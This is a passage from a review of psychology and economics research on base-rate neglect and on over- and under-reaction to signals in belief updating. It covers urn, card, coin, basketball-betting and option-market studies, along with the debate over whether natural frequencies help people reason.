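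The result has held up for decades. Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, quotes a 2014 survey from *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which 14 of 61 respondents gave the correct answer of 2% to a similar problem and 27 answered 95%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites an earlier study of breast-cancer screening in which 95 of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the correct figure was 7.8%. According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians solve such problems in only about 10% of cases when the numbers are given as percentages, as they usually are. They often confuse the probability of disease given a positive test with the test's sensitivity, which is the probability of a positive test given the disease.

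This confusion produces base-rate neglect, but it differs from giving a known prior too little weight because a physician who mixes up the two probabilities has answered a different question. Johnson and Tubau add that the typical mistake depends on how the question is asked, and that in some formats people often answer with the base rate alone. We can see from answers to verbal problems that the base rate is missing, but we learn much less about why.

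### Draws that people can watch

Grether tested whether Kahneman and Tversky's findings would hold with real random draws, practice and money. He used containers of balls so that participants could see how chance entered the problem. A draw from a container also leaves people much less room than a story does to fill in details of their own.

In Grether's 1980 experiment, a ball of a certain type made up two thirds of container A and half of container B, and participants saw six draws from one of the two. These proportions let him create cases in which a sample resembled the less probable container. A sample with four balls of that type matches the proportions of A exactly, but it is only 1.4 times as probable from A as from B. If the prior probability of A is one third, its probability after the sample is 41%, so B is the better guess. Similarly, a sample with three such balls matches the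 proportions of B exactly, but if A has a prior of two thirds, A is still more likely, at 58%.

Benjamin reports that Grether's participants leaned towards the container that the sample matched more than their weights on the signal and the prior would explain. Some of them received a bonus for guessing correctly. The evidence for this tendency was much less clear in two similar experiments that Grether published in 1992. Participants under-used the prior in one of his 1992 experiments and over-used it in another.

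Other experiments with draws mostly had results similar to those of the verbal problems. Benjamin found seven that varied the prior probabilities. Participants gave the prior too little weight in five of them and too much in two, including Grether's. Neglect therefore doesn't depend on vivid characters or misleading stories, but it is less uniform with draws than the cab problem would suggest, and some groups of participants didn't show it at all.

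### How much of the prior survives

People who completely neglected base rates would give the same answer whatever the base rate, and after an uninformative signal they would always say 50%. The median answer about Dick and the most common answer to the cab problem fit this pattern, but most other data do not.

Benjamin's review gives the best overall estimate of base-rate neglect. He pooled experiments in which people saw one sample of draws and then stated a probability. Because c, the weight people give the sample, varies with the sample, he first estimated how people interpreted each kind of sample when the prior was 50-50. For problems with unequal priors, he then subtracted the sample's estimated effect from each answer and compared the remainder with the prior odds.

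The estimate of d is 0.60, with a standard error of 0.07. It is based on 15 papers, but only the seven that contain problems with unequal priors determine its value. In the six papers that paid participants for accuracy, d is 0.43. His third pooled estimate is for experiments in which people received signals one at a time and revised their probabilities after each one.

| Experiments | Signal weight c | Prior weight d |
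|---|---|---|
| One sample, all papers | 0.20 (14 papers) | 0.60 (15 papers) |
| One sample, paid for accuracy | 0.38 (6 papers) | 0.43 (6 papers) |
| Signals one at a time | 0.53 (8 papers) | 0.88 (8 papers) |

Both weights are below 1 in every row, so the typical participant makes both errors. Individual papers vary more. Among the eight with sequential signals, c ranges from 0.25 to 1.23 and d from 0.51 to 1.88, so in a few papers one of the weights is above 1, which is the opposite error.

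If d is 0.60, a base rate of 15% affects people's answers as much as a base rate of 26% should. In the cab problem, people who gave the prior this much weight and weighed the witness's testimony correctly would answer 59%, well above the correct 41% but well below the 80% that most verbal versions produced. With the estimate of 0.43 from paid experiments, they would answer 66%.

The estimate of c is higher with payment, but the estimate of d is not. The paid and unpaid experiments also differ in other ways, and the two estimates of d are not far apart given their standard errors, so I would be cautious about concluding that payment makes people read the sample more carefully without making them use the prior more.

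For a single step, the 0.88 in the last row is much milder neglect than 0.60, but it applies again at each step, so after four signals a starting prior has only 0.88^4, or about 0.60, of its proper weight.

Averages like these can also combine people who respond to signals very differently. Benjamin cites several sequential experiments in which a third to a half of the participants did not change their answer after a signal. In Grether's formula, such people have a c of 0 and a d of 1. They lower the average c and raise the average d, so the participants who did respond may have neglected the prior more than the average d of 0.88 would imply.

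### One bead at a time

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, designed an experiment to test two predictions of the model of sequential neglect described earlier. A person with a d below 1 should give recent signals more weight than old ones, and their belief should move less, in log odds, after a signal that agrees with it than after one that contradicts it.

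Participants saw a blue box with mostly blue beads and a green box with mostly green ones, in proportions of 51 to 49, 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. The computer chose one box at random and hid it. Participants then saw eight beads from it, one at a time. Before the first bead and after each one, they stated how likely it was to be one box rather than the other, and the payment rewarded honest answers. The beads stayed in view, so nobody had to remember them.

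Each sequence was paired with another that had the same beads in reverse order. If five of the eight beads are blue and the proportions are 60 to 40, the surplus of two blue beads gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, whatever the order. A person with a d of 0.88 and a c of 0.51, the values that the researchers used in a simulation, would end at 50% if the five blue beads came first and at 63% if they came last.

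In the first study, with 151 people, both predictions held. Final beliefs were higher when the favourable beads came late, and the gap grew as the order became more lopsided. Participants also updated less after beads that agreed with their current belief, and this effect grew as they became more certain. The researchers fitted ten models, and the best one included a weight on the prior, typically below 1. People with lower weights showed larger order effects (correlation −0.60). Most weights were above 0.75, so the neglect at each step was mild, and some were above 1.

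Since all the beads stayed on the screen, the order effects are further evidence that people don't go back to their original prior and count all the beads again.

The model doesn't explain every effect of order. Benjamin lists several older experiments in which the first signals had more influence than those in the middle, which neglect of the prior can't produce. Most experiments on order effects compare a sequence with its reverse, which shows only whether the early or the late signals have the stronger effect. The mirror-image pairs have the same limitation, so they show that recent beads have more influence on balance but don't rule out a smaller advantage for the earliest beads over those in the middle.

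Ashinoff and colleagues also tested whether base-rate neglect in the laboratory is associated with unusual beliefs, which they measured with a questionnaire about convictions that psychiatrists call delusions when extreme. The first study found no relationship, but very few of its participants had high scores. For the second, they screened participants in advance and compared 34 high scorers with 57 low scorers. The high scorers gave the prior less weight, but the two groups' weights on the signal did not differ reliably. The difference in prior weights was modest (p = 0.018), and both groups showed the same order effects. I'd treat this as a tentative finding that needs another study, especially since the order effects are the more direct sign of neglect.

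### Judgements about people

Many early examples involved judging a person from a description, and experienced judges make the same mistake when the stakes are real. Officers on an Israeli army selection board assessed candidates over several days, then predicted each successful candidate's final grade in officer training school. Kahneman and Tversky compared the predictions with the results in over 200 cases. The officers predicted too few failures, but otherwise their predicted grades were spread as widely as the actual ones.

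The officers' predictions varied far too widely. When an assessment says little about the outcome, the best prediction for most candidates is close to the average, which serves as the prior here. The officers all knew of research that put the correlation between their assessments and later performance at only 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.4, predictions should vary 40% as much as the grades do. The officers could have produced this pattern by neglecting the average or by overestimating how well the assessment predicts performance, and the data can't distinguish the two. The second explanation is less plausible, though, because the officers knew the research on their own record.

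Neglecting base rates causes the most trouble when a trait is rare. Bar-Hillel cites an argument by the psychologist David Lykken about companies that give lie-detector tests to all their employees. Suppose 2% of the staff have stolen something and the test is right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 employees, 18 of the 20 thieves fail the test, and so do 98 of the 980 honest people. Roughly five in six of those who fail are innocent. Legal scholars have made the same point about locking people up because an expert has judged them dangerous.

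More recently, *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, published in *Management Science*, links the error to hiring and similar decisions. Economists use "statistical discrimination" to mean judging an individual by beliefs about their group, and it is inaccurate when those beliefs are false. Neglecting a base rate can easily produce such a false belief. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job, and seven of the men and three of the women are outstanding. An employer who notices that 70% of the outstanding applicants are men may conclude that a man is the safer choice. But men are 80% of all applicants, and a given man has about a 9% chance of being outstanding, compared with 15% for a given woman.

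## Experiments in which people read too much into a signal

In most urn experiments, both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, so a belief can be too strong only if people read too much into the signal. These experiments mostly found under-inference, but people over-infer in the same design when the sample is small and lopsided, or when the signal is much weaker than those normally used in urn experiments.

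### Extreme evidence from small samples

Griffin and Tversky's 1992 paper, *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence*, separates two aspects of evidence. Its "strength" is how extreme it is, like the warmth of a letter of recommendation or the share of heads in a sample. Its "weight" is how much credence it deserves, which depends on things like the letter writer's credibility or the size of the sample. Their hypothesis was that people respond to the first and pay too little attention to the second. (These terms are Griffin and Tversky's own. The likelihood ratio depends on both aspects, so I'll call them extremeness and sample size.)

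*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force that includes an earlier manuscript of the paper, gives the details. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw twelve samples of spins, all with more heads than tails, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose estimates were closest to the correct answers won $20.

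As with Edwards's poker chips, only the surplus matters, and each surplus head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 1.5. With h heads and t tails in n spins, and equal priors:

ln(odds of a heads bias) = n × [(h − t) / n] × ln(1.5)

The formula multiplies the sample size by the extremeness of the sample, so doubling either one has the same effect. The table gives the students' median answers.

| Surplus of heads | Correct answer | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
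|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% | |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 80% | 67% | 59.5% | |
| 5 | 88% | | 92.5% | 77% | 64.5% | 60% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer across each row, but the students' answers fall steadily as the samples grow. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence, but the students gave the first too much weight (a signal weight c of about 1.4) and the second far too little (a c of about 0.3). In a regression on the medians, a sample's extremeness had nearly six times as much influence as its size.

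Tversky and Griffin used this result to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. Edwards had shown people long sequences of chips with a moderate majority of one colour, and the table shows under-inference for samples of that kind. Tversky and Kahneman had studied scientists who put too much faith in striking results from small samples, and the table shows over-inference when samples are small and lopsided.

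A second experiment changed the alternative hypothesis. Fifty students considered an imaginary coin called a quinta. Half of all quintas land heads 60% of the time, and the other half land heads 25% of the time. For another coin, the libnar, the two rates were 60% and 50%. After ten heads in twelve spins, the probability that the coin is the 60% type is 80% for a libnar and over 99.9% for a quinta, but the students' median answers were 85% and 90%. After seven heads in twelve, the correct answers were 54% and 95%, and the medians were 55% and 65%. The students apparently judged how well the sample fitted a 60% coin and hardly considered how badly it fitted the alternative. As a result, they were slightly overconfident when the alternative was similar and far too cautious when it was very different.

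The student samples were small, and the over-inference was mild compared with the under-inference. But the experiments showed that the same people can make both errors in the same session.

### Knowing the direction but not the size

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler noticed a gap in the evidence for under-inference. In every experiment in Benjamin's survey where people saw one signal that was equally accurate for both hypotheses, the signal was at least 60% accurate. Augenblick and colleagues predicted that people would over-infer from weaker signals.

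In their model, people often know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how far, as when a good poll raises a candidate's chances by an unclear amount. Someone with no idea how strong each poll was would treat every good poll as moderately good news, and so would overreact to weak polls and underreact to strong ones. Most people can roughly estimate a signal's strength, but because they know the estimate is rough, they adjust it towards the strength they would expect from a typical signal.

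The model measures a signal's strength, S, as the absolute value of the log of its likelihood ratio. It assumes that people's estimates of S are right on average, tend to be higher for stronger signals, and are never perfect. It also assumes that a person's final judgement lies between their estimate and what they expected beforehand. Augenblick and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one switching point. On average, people over-infer from signals weaker than this and under-infer from stronger ones. This holds even if people don't combine their expectation and their estimate by Bayes' rule.

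For their data they use a special case with two parameters:

perceived strength = k × S^β

β is between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive people are to differences in strength. Perception is correct when β and k both equal 1. The signal weight c, which is perceived strength divided by S, is therefore k × S^(β − 1), and it falls as the signal gets stronger. The switching point is the S at which c equals 1.

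Augenblick and colleagues' prediction depends heavily on the assumption that people know a signal's direction. If people are unsure of the direction as well as the size, their model predicts under-inference in general. In a related model by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, people who are unsure of their reasoning also under-infer in general, because they stay close to the prior.

### The card experiments

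To test the model, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online in 2021. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed participants one card from it. One deck had more spades than diamonds, and the other had more diamonds by the same margin. Participants saw the exact number of each suit in both decks and estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The accuracy of the signal, the share of cards in the majority suit, ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward numbers that made the correct answer hard to calculate. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $100 or $10, and accurate answers improved their chance of getting $100.

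Almost everyone updated in the right direction. On average, people responded more to stronger signals, but the increase was too small. They over-inferred when accuracy was below 60% and under-inferred when it was at least two thirds, with mixed results in between. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. The best-fitting values were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, which put the switch from over-inference to under-inference at an accuracy of 64%. The table shows what the fitted curve implies for several signals.

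| Accuracy of the signal (and correct answer) | Signal weight c | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.3 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.86 | 72% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

The over-inference is large relative to the correct update but small in percentage points. People who see a card that should move them from 50% to 55% overshoot by 1.5 points, while those who see a card that should move them to 90% stop about seven points short. Over-inference from weak signals will therefore matter most where weak signals arrive constantly.

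When both decks had the same composition, 96% of participants who saw a card answered exactly 50%, so people apparently do not simply dislike giving that answer. The colour of the deck and the suit of the card made no detectable difference, but deck size did. The switching point was 68% for the large decks and 61% for the small ones. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may have paid some attention to the difference between the numbers of cards as well as to their ratio. A majority of 20 cards is a weaker signal in a deck of 1,665 than in a deck of 337.

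If the pattern comes from rough estimates, it should be stronger in people whose estimates are rougher. It was stronger in participants whose answers were more erratic, in those who scored worse on a short reasoning test, and in earlier rounds, when people had less practice. It was also stronger when the two decks were not mirror images, which makes the problem harder (β fell to 0.56). These results support the explanation, although none directly measures how precise anyone's estimate was.

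When participants could pay for cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Augenblick and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive and wonder whether a similar insensitivity to quality helps explain the demand for poor news sources.

A follow-up in 2024, with 500 new participants, tested whether the result holds when the prior is not 50-50. There were two, three or four decks, only one of them green, so the prior probability of green was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern was the same, with a β of 0.61 and a switching point of 68%. Participants neglected the prior only slightly, and allowing for this changed the results little. In the model fitted to all the answers, the prior weight d was 0.94, much closer to 1 than Benjamin's pooled estimate for single samples. This may be because participants could see the number of decks, which made the prior harder to overlook. They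 neglected the prior significantly after strong signals and not at all after weak ones, so neglecting the prior and misweighting the signal may not be entirely independent errors.

### Basketball fans

Problems about decks of 1,665 cards resemble a mathematics test, and people might reason differently about familiar subjects. For their third experiment, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 American basketball fans and described situations in games between two unnamed teams. Each sequence started with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters. Participants learned the score, which team had the ball and the leading team's true chance of winning. They then learned whether the next shot went in and gave their own estimate of the new chance. They repeated this for three more possessions.

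A basket is weak evidence about who will win if it comes early in the game and strong evidence if it comes near the end. The researchers took the correct probabilities from a public calculator based on records of past games. Their own versions of the calculator gave very similar results.

The fans knew that later baskets count for more, but underestimated the difference. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times their proper weight and events in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it, switching from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter. They were less sensitive to signal strength than the card players, with a β of 0.41 and a k of 0.40.

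These values put the switching point at the strength of a signal that is right about 55% of the time, compared with 64% in the first card experiment. Card players would slightly over-read a signal that is right 60% of the time, while basketball fans would under-read it. The model allows for this difference because people's idea of a typical signal can vary with the setting, but it doesn't predict what that idea will be. Its central prediction is that a switching point exists, and judging whether people will overreact to a particular piece of news requires knowing where that point is.

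### Betting and financial markets

In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so researchers can't compare beliefs with it. Augenblick and colleagues instead used a property of beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. For such a belief, the expected sum of squared changes in the probability p equals the expected fall in p × (1 − p), the measure of uncertainty described earlier.

Suppose a team leads by one point, two more points remain to be scored, and each team is equally likely to score each of them. The leader's chance of winning, p, is 75%, and uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p), is 0.1875. After the next point, p is either 100% or 50%, so it moves by 25 percentage points either way, a squared change of 0.0625. Uncertainty becomes either 0 or 0.25, which averages 0.125, so it also falls by 0.0625 on average. When people over-infer, their squared changes are larger on average than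 the fall in their uncertainty, and when they under-infer, the changes are smaller.

The first dataset came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other. It contained over 5 million transactions between 2006 and 2014 on about 260,000 soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football games. The odds at each moment imply a probability that a team will win. The researchers used the time left in the game as a proxy for signal strength, since what happens in a game matters more as the end approaches.

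In all five sports, implied probabilities moved too much early in the game and too little later. In basketball the switch came at about the end of the third quarter, close to where it did in the experiment with fans. Augenblick and colleagues also divided games into 24 time windows and regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. Bayesian beliefs would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slopes ranged from 0.81 in basketball to 0.945 in ice hockey, and every intercept was above zero. The typical intercept, about 0.0018, equals the movement produced when a probability rises three percentage points and falls back without new information.

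The second dataset consisted of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2018. The price of an option depends on where investors think the index will be on a fixed future date, so a set of option prices implies a probability for each range of outcomes. The implied probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before that date, and too little after that. The slope was 0.68, further from 1 than in any of the sports. Option prices also reflect investors' dislike of losing money when the economy is doing badly, but adjusting for this only raised the slope to 0.73.

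The market evidence about the cause is less conclusive than the experiments. Base-rate neglect also makes beliefs move too much, and the market data can't separate it from over-inference. It doesn't easily explain why prices move too little near the end, but another bias might. For instance, if people treat all probabilities as closer to the middle than they are, the effect is much like constant under-inference. Prices also reflect whoever is trading, and may react to news more than the average person's beliefs do. The best reason for accepting the over-inference explanation is that the experiments, in which researchers controlled the prior and the signal, produced the same switch from too much movement to too little.

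### Why urn experiments and markets seemed to disagree

For decades, the laboratory evidence pointed to underreaction, while share prices appeared to swing much more than the news justified. The results on weak signals explain much of this difference. A chip drawn from a 70-30 bag is a relatively strong signal, and the daily news about where the stock market will be in four months is a very weak one, so the same people would underreact in the laboratory and overreact in the market.

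This also fits two findings from the 1960s: conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative, and estimates in Edwards's experiment with very weak evidence were usually too extreme. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that it might also apply to company news, though they offer no direct evidence for this. Investors tend to underreact to a surprising earnings announcement, which is strong news about profits in the near future, and to overreact to a string of good results, which is weak evidence about the distant future.

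However, signal strength can't be the whole explanation. Griffin and Tversky's students inferred too little from nine heads in seventeen, which is weak evidence, and too much from five in five, which is much stronger. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, and that the reduction is about the same at all strengths. This may be why Phillips and Edwards's participants were conservative about 60-40 bags. A single chip from such a bag is weak enough evidence that the fitted curve predicts slight over-inference, but the participants saw twenty chips.

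### Signals with several features

*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) offers one explanation for such results, in which a signal's strength depends on several features of the situation. In the model, people start with an estimate of that strength based on experience and adjust it for each feature only as far as they pay attention to that feature. If they neglect one feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. But when they are insensitive to several features, neglecting one can make them too sensitive to another, and they may then overreact to weak and strong signals alike. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support the model.

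The coin problem can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose someone treats every sample as if it contained six spins. They read two heads in three spins as four heads in six, a surplus of two heads over tails instead of one. They read three heads in three spins as six in six, a surplus of six instead of three. They give both samples twice the proper weight, even though the second is three times as strong as the first. With seventeen spins, the same habit makes them give every sample too little weight. Griffin and Tversky's students also gave too much weight to both samples of three spins and too little to all three samples of seventeen.

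The number of possible explanations could also matter. Most urn experiments have two hypotheses, while someone judging a company or a patient may have to consider many. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people first simplify a problem by attending only to the most salient possibilities, and then process the signal imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction when there are many possibilities or when signals are noisy or surprising, and underreaction when the problem is simple and signals are precise or expected. An earlier version (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) reports preregistered experiments in support of the model. According to Augenblick and colleagues, one of these experiments also confirmed many of the patterns in their first card experiment.

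An example shows why having more possibilities could lead to overreaction. Suppose there are five equally likely bags, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the chips are red, and someone draws a red chip. The correct probability of the 90% bag is then 36%, and the expected share of red chips in the bag rises from 50% to 66%. A person who considers only the two bags that a red chip most resembles, the 70% and 90% bags, puts the probability of the 90% bag at 56% and expects 81% of the chips to be red. This person compares those two bags correctly but ignores the other three. That is a different mistake from over-reading the chip, although both make the final belief too strong. With only two bags, there would be none to ignore, and the person's imprecision would be the only source of error.

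How people react to a signal also depends on the question they have to answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted to signals when they inferred an underlying state and overreacted to the same signals when they revised forecasts, so signal strength can't explain the difference. Augenblick and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that their model could be extended to forecasts, because studies find less overreaction when the effects of a shock last longer, and a longer-lasting shock is stronger news about the future.

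### Two signals of a rare event

People can also miss strong evidence because it looks weak. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), Piccione and Rubinstein pose a problem about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. If a baby tests positive on both, how likely is it to have the trait?

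The answer is 98.3%. Before any test, the odds that a baby has the trait are 1 to 99. A positive result on test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, so its likelihood ratio is 231. A positive result on test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, so its likelihood ratio is about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1. A positive result on test B raises the probability from 1% to 20%, though it seems unimpressive because four in five babies with that result don't have the trait.

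Piccione and Rubinstein gave a similar question to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia, with "a very small proportion" in place of 1%. Of 93 students, 3% answered 91% or more, which is the correct range if the trait affects at most 5% of babies. A fifth averaged the two figures, 70% and 20%, and answered 45%. Another 14% gave the larger figure, and 14% multiplied the figures to get 14%. Only a fifth gave an answer above 70%, even though a second positive test should raise the probability. When the figures were 80% and 60%, 1% of students answered correctly. Piccione and Rubinstein did not pay for accuracy because they wanted only to show that such rules are common. The exact shares therefore aren't a guide to how often people use each rule elsewhere.

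This does not isolate how people read signals, because the prior matters too. The figures of 70% and 20% already include the low base rate, so combining them correctly means counting it only once. Someone who combined them as if the base rate were 50% would answer 37%. Averaging is a different mistake, similar to the one that Bar-Hillel's participants made with two witnesses. It can lower a person's belief after a supporting signal even when the person has not neglected the prior in the sense of Grether's formula.

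Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the mistake would have serious consequences in a jury. Two jurors each start with a 10% probability that a defendant is guilty, and each receives independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. The defendant is convicted only if both vote to convict, and each juror wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 8/9. One piece of incriminating evidence raises the probability to 50%, and two raise it to 90%. Bayesian jurors can each vote according to their own evidence, since a juror's vote matters only if the other has also voted to convict. They then convict 81% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. Jurors who average the two pieces of evidence never get above 50%, so they acquit everyone.

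## Why the weight given to a base rate varies

People fairly consistently give weak signals too much weight and strong signals too little. Their neglect of base rates is less consistent. The median answer to the cab problem was 80%, but when Bar-Hillel put the same numbers into a story about the motors of a pumping station, the median was 40%, almost exactly right. A fixed tendency to underweight priors can't produce both answers. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations for the difference, and researchers have tested predictions from most of them.

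### The same numbers in different stories

Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, reports an experiment that he ran for his diploma thesis at the University of Konstanz in 1988. Each of 48 people, nearly all of them students, solved twelve problems. Some were about urns and balls and others about cabs and witnesses, but all had the same structure. One colour had a base rate of 10% to 20%, and either one or three signals favoured that colour, each of them right 70% to 85% of the time. These are the average answers to the versions that Kopp worded as probabilities:

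| | One signal | Three signals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 38% | 88% |
| Urns and balls | 38% | 36% |
| Cabs and witnesses | 60% | 72% |

The average answer for a single ball is right only by accident, since just 29% of participants came close to the correct figure. About a third answered with the base rate, and a quarter answered with the accuracy of the signal. Three balls of the same colour should have made participants fairly sure which urn the balls came from, but the average answer hardly changed. In the cab problem with one witness, 60% of participants answered with the witness's accuracy, and 2% came close to the correct answer.

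Because everyone solved every problem, some participants may have carried a method over from one story to the next, which would make the stories look more alike than they are. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, avoided this by giving the two stories, with identical numbers, to separate groups. In the urn version, a computer chose urn A with a probability of 25% and urn B with 75%. Urn A held 80% green balls and urn B held 20%. The computer then drew a green ball from the chosen urn. In the cab version, 25% of the cabs were Green, and a witness who was right 80% of the time said the cab was Green. The correct answer to both problems is 57%.

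The average answer in the urn version was 52%, but most answers fell at 25% (the base rate), 50% or 80% (the accuracy of the signal). In the cab version, many more people answered 80%, the cluster at 50% almost vanished, and the average rose above the correct answer.

These clusters affect how we should read Grether's weights. Suppose half of a group answers 25% and the other half 80%. The first half have a signal weight c of 0 and a prior weight d of 1, and the second half have the reverse. A regression on everyone's answers would put both weights at 0.5, although nobody in the group has those weights. Benjamin's pooled estimate of 0.60 for d may therefore partly reflect how many people ignore the base rate, not only how much each person discounts it.

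### Resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. This accounts for the results of the engineer-lawyer and Tom W. problems, and for the answer of 50% about Dick, whose description fitted both professions equally well.

Representativeness, or judging by fit, has more trouble explaining how people answer urn and cab problems. A green ball fits a mostly green urn about as well as a report of "Green" fits a Green cab, so people who judge by fit should neglect the base rate equally in both. They don't, and fit can't explain why so many people answer an urn problem with the base rate alone. Other psychologists had already objected that the idea was too vague to test. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, wrote that after two decades of research representativeness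 was still "a vague and ill-defined notion".

People judge by resemblance more when a question is worded in some ways than in others. Bordalo and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to compare the likelihood of two sequences from a fair coin, six heads in a row and five heads followed by a tail. The two are equally likely, and 54% of participants answered correctly. Most of the rest thought the sequence with a tail was more likely, presumably because it looks more typical of a fair coin. Another group of about 1,000 was told that the first five flips were heads and asked whether the sixth was more likely to be heads or tails. This is an equivalent question, but 68% answered correctly. A theory of base-rate neglect therefore has to explain when resemblance influences people's judgments.

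### Counts instead of percentages

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed base-rate neglect to the way experimenters present the numbers. Percentages are a recent invention. For most of human history, people learned how common things were by meeting cases one at a time, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage assume that human reasoning about uncertainty evolved to work with the resulting counts. On this view, a person who fails with percentages may still reason soundly with counts.

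Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. These are whole numbers from a single population, divided into groups and then subgroups. In the earlier example of the store's bags, 15 of the 20 red bags test "red", and so do 20 of the 80 blue ones. The answer, 15 out of 35, takes one addition, and the solver can ignore the totals of 20 red and 80 blue bags because the 15 and the 20 already reflect them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage conclude that ignoring base rates is "perfectly rational" for someone who learns from such counts.

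Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including the cab problem. Each student worked through every problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. An answer was accepted only if the figure was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. With the usual three pieces of information, students solved 16% of the problems given in percentages and 46% of those given in counts. With a shorter version that gave only the two figures needed, the rates were 28% and 50%.

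These rates measure exact solutions, so they don't show how much weight people gave the base rate. The most common mistake in the study was to multiply the base rate by the probability of the signal under the hypothesis, which in the bag problem gives 20% × 75% = 15%. Someone who does this has used the base rate but left out the blue bags that test "red".

In their 2007 review *Base-rate respect*, Barbey and Sloman offer a different explanation of why counts help. They argue that counts make it easier to see how smaller groups fit inside larger ones, which people can reason about well once they see it, and that people have no special ability with frequencies. When the groups are hidden, they argue, people answer by quick association. If they are right, percentages should also help when the problem makes the groups clear, and counts that hide the groups should not.

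Barbey and Sloman cite a test by Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez in which French undergraduates read about a patient who had "4 chances out of 100" of an infection, with 3 of those 4 linked to a positive test. When asked directly for the chance of infection given a positive test, 8% of the students answered correctly. When asked first for the patient's chances of testing positive, and then for how many of those went with infection, 43% did. With counts of people in place of chances, the same change of question raised accuracy from 18% to 58%. When the counts came from separate samples that did not fit inside one another, nobody solved the problem.

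The chances in this experiment are whole numbers nested in other whole numbers, so a defender of natural frequencies could argue that they are really natural frequencies. That objection is harder to make against a test by Steven Sloman and others, which kept the percentages and added a diagram of nested circles. With the diagram, 48% of 25 participants solved the problem, compared with 20% of a similar group without it.

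The benefit of stating problems in counts rather than percentages varies a good deal. In the studies that Barbey and Sloman tabulate, 5% to 24% of people solved problems stated in percentages, and 31% to 72% solved them in counts. According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the averages at about 4% for percentages and 24% for counts. Counts also helped medical students, who solved 7% of problems in percentages and 45% in counts (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*), and managers, who solved 20% in percentages and 39% in counts (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*).

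About three quarters of people still fail Bayesian problems when the numbers are given as counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of them turn the counts back into percentages and then can't solve the problem. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. That result fits poorly with the idea that everyone has inherited an ability to reason with counts.

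Visible groups don't fully explain the variation either. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a tree diagram raised accuracy from 6% to 22% with percentages and from 42% to 60% with counts, so counts without a diagram did better than percentages with one. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people solved more problems when they could move cards around, whether the problem used counts or probabilities, and not simply because the cards showed every group. In their response to the commentaries on their review, Barbey and Sloman noted general agreement that visible groups reduce neglect, but much less agreement with their wider theory that the mind has one system for association and another for rules.

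### Base rates that point to a cause

The pumping station example suggests another explanation, that people use a base rate when they can learn something from it about what produced the event. A motor that caused 85% of past breakdowns seems to be a bad motor, but the share of Green cabs in a city is no evidence of how Green drivers behave.

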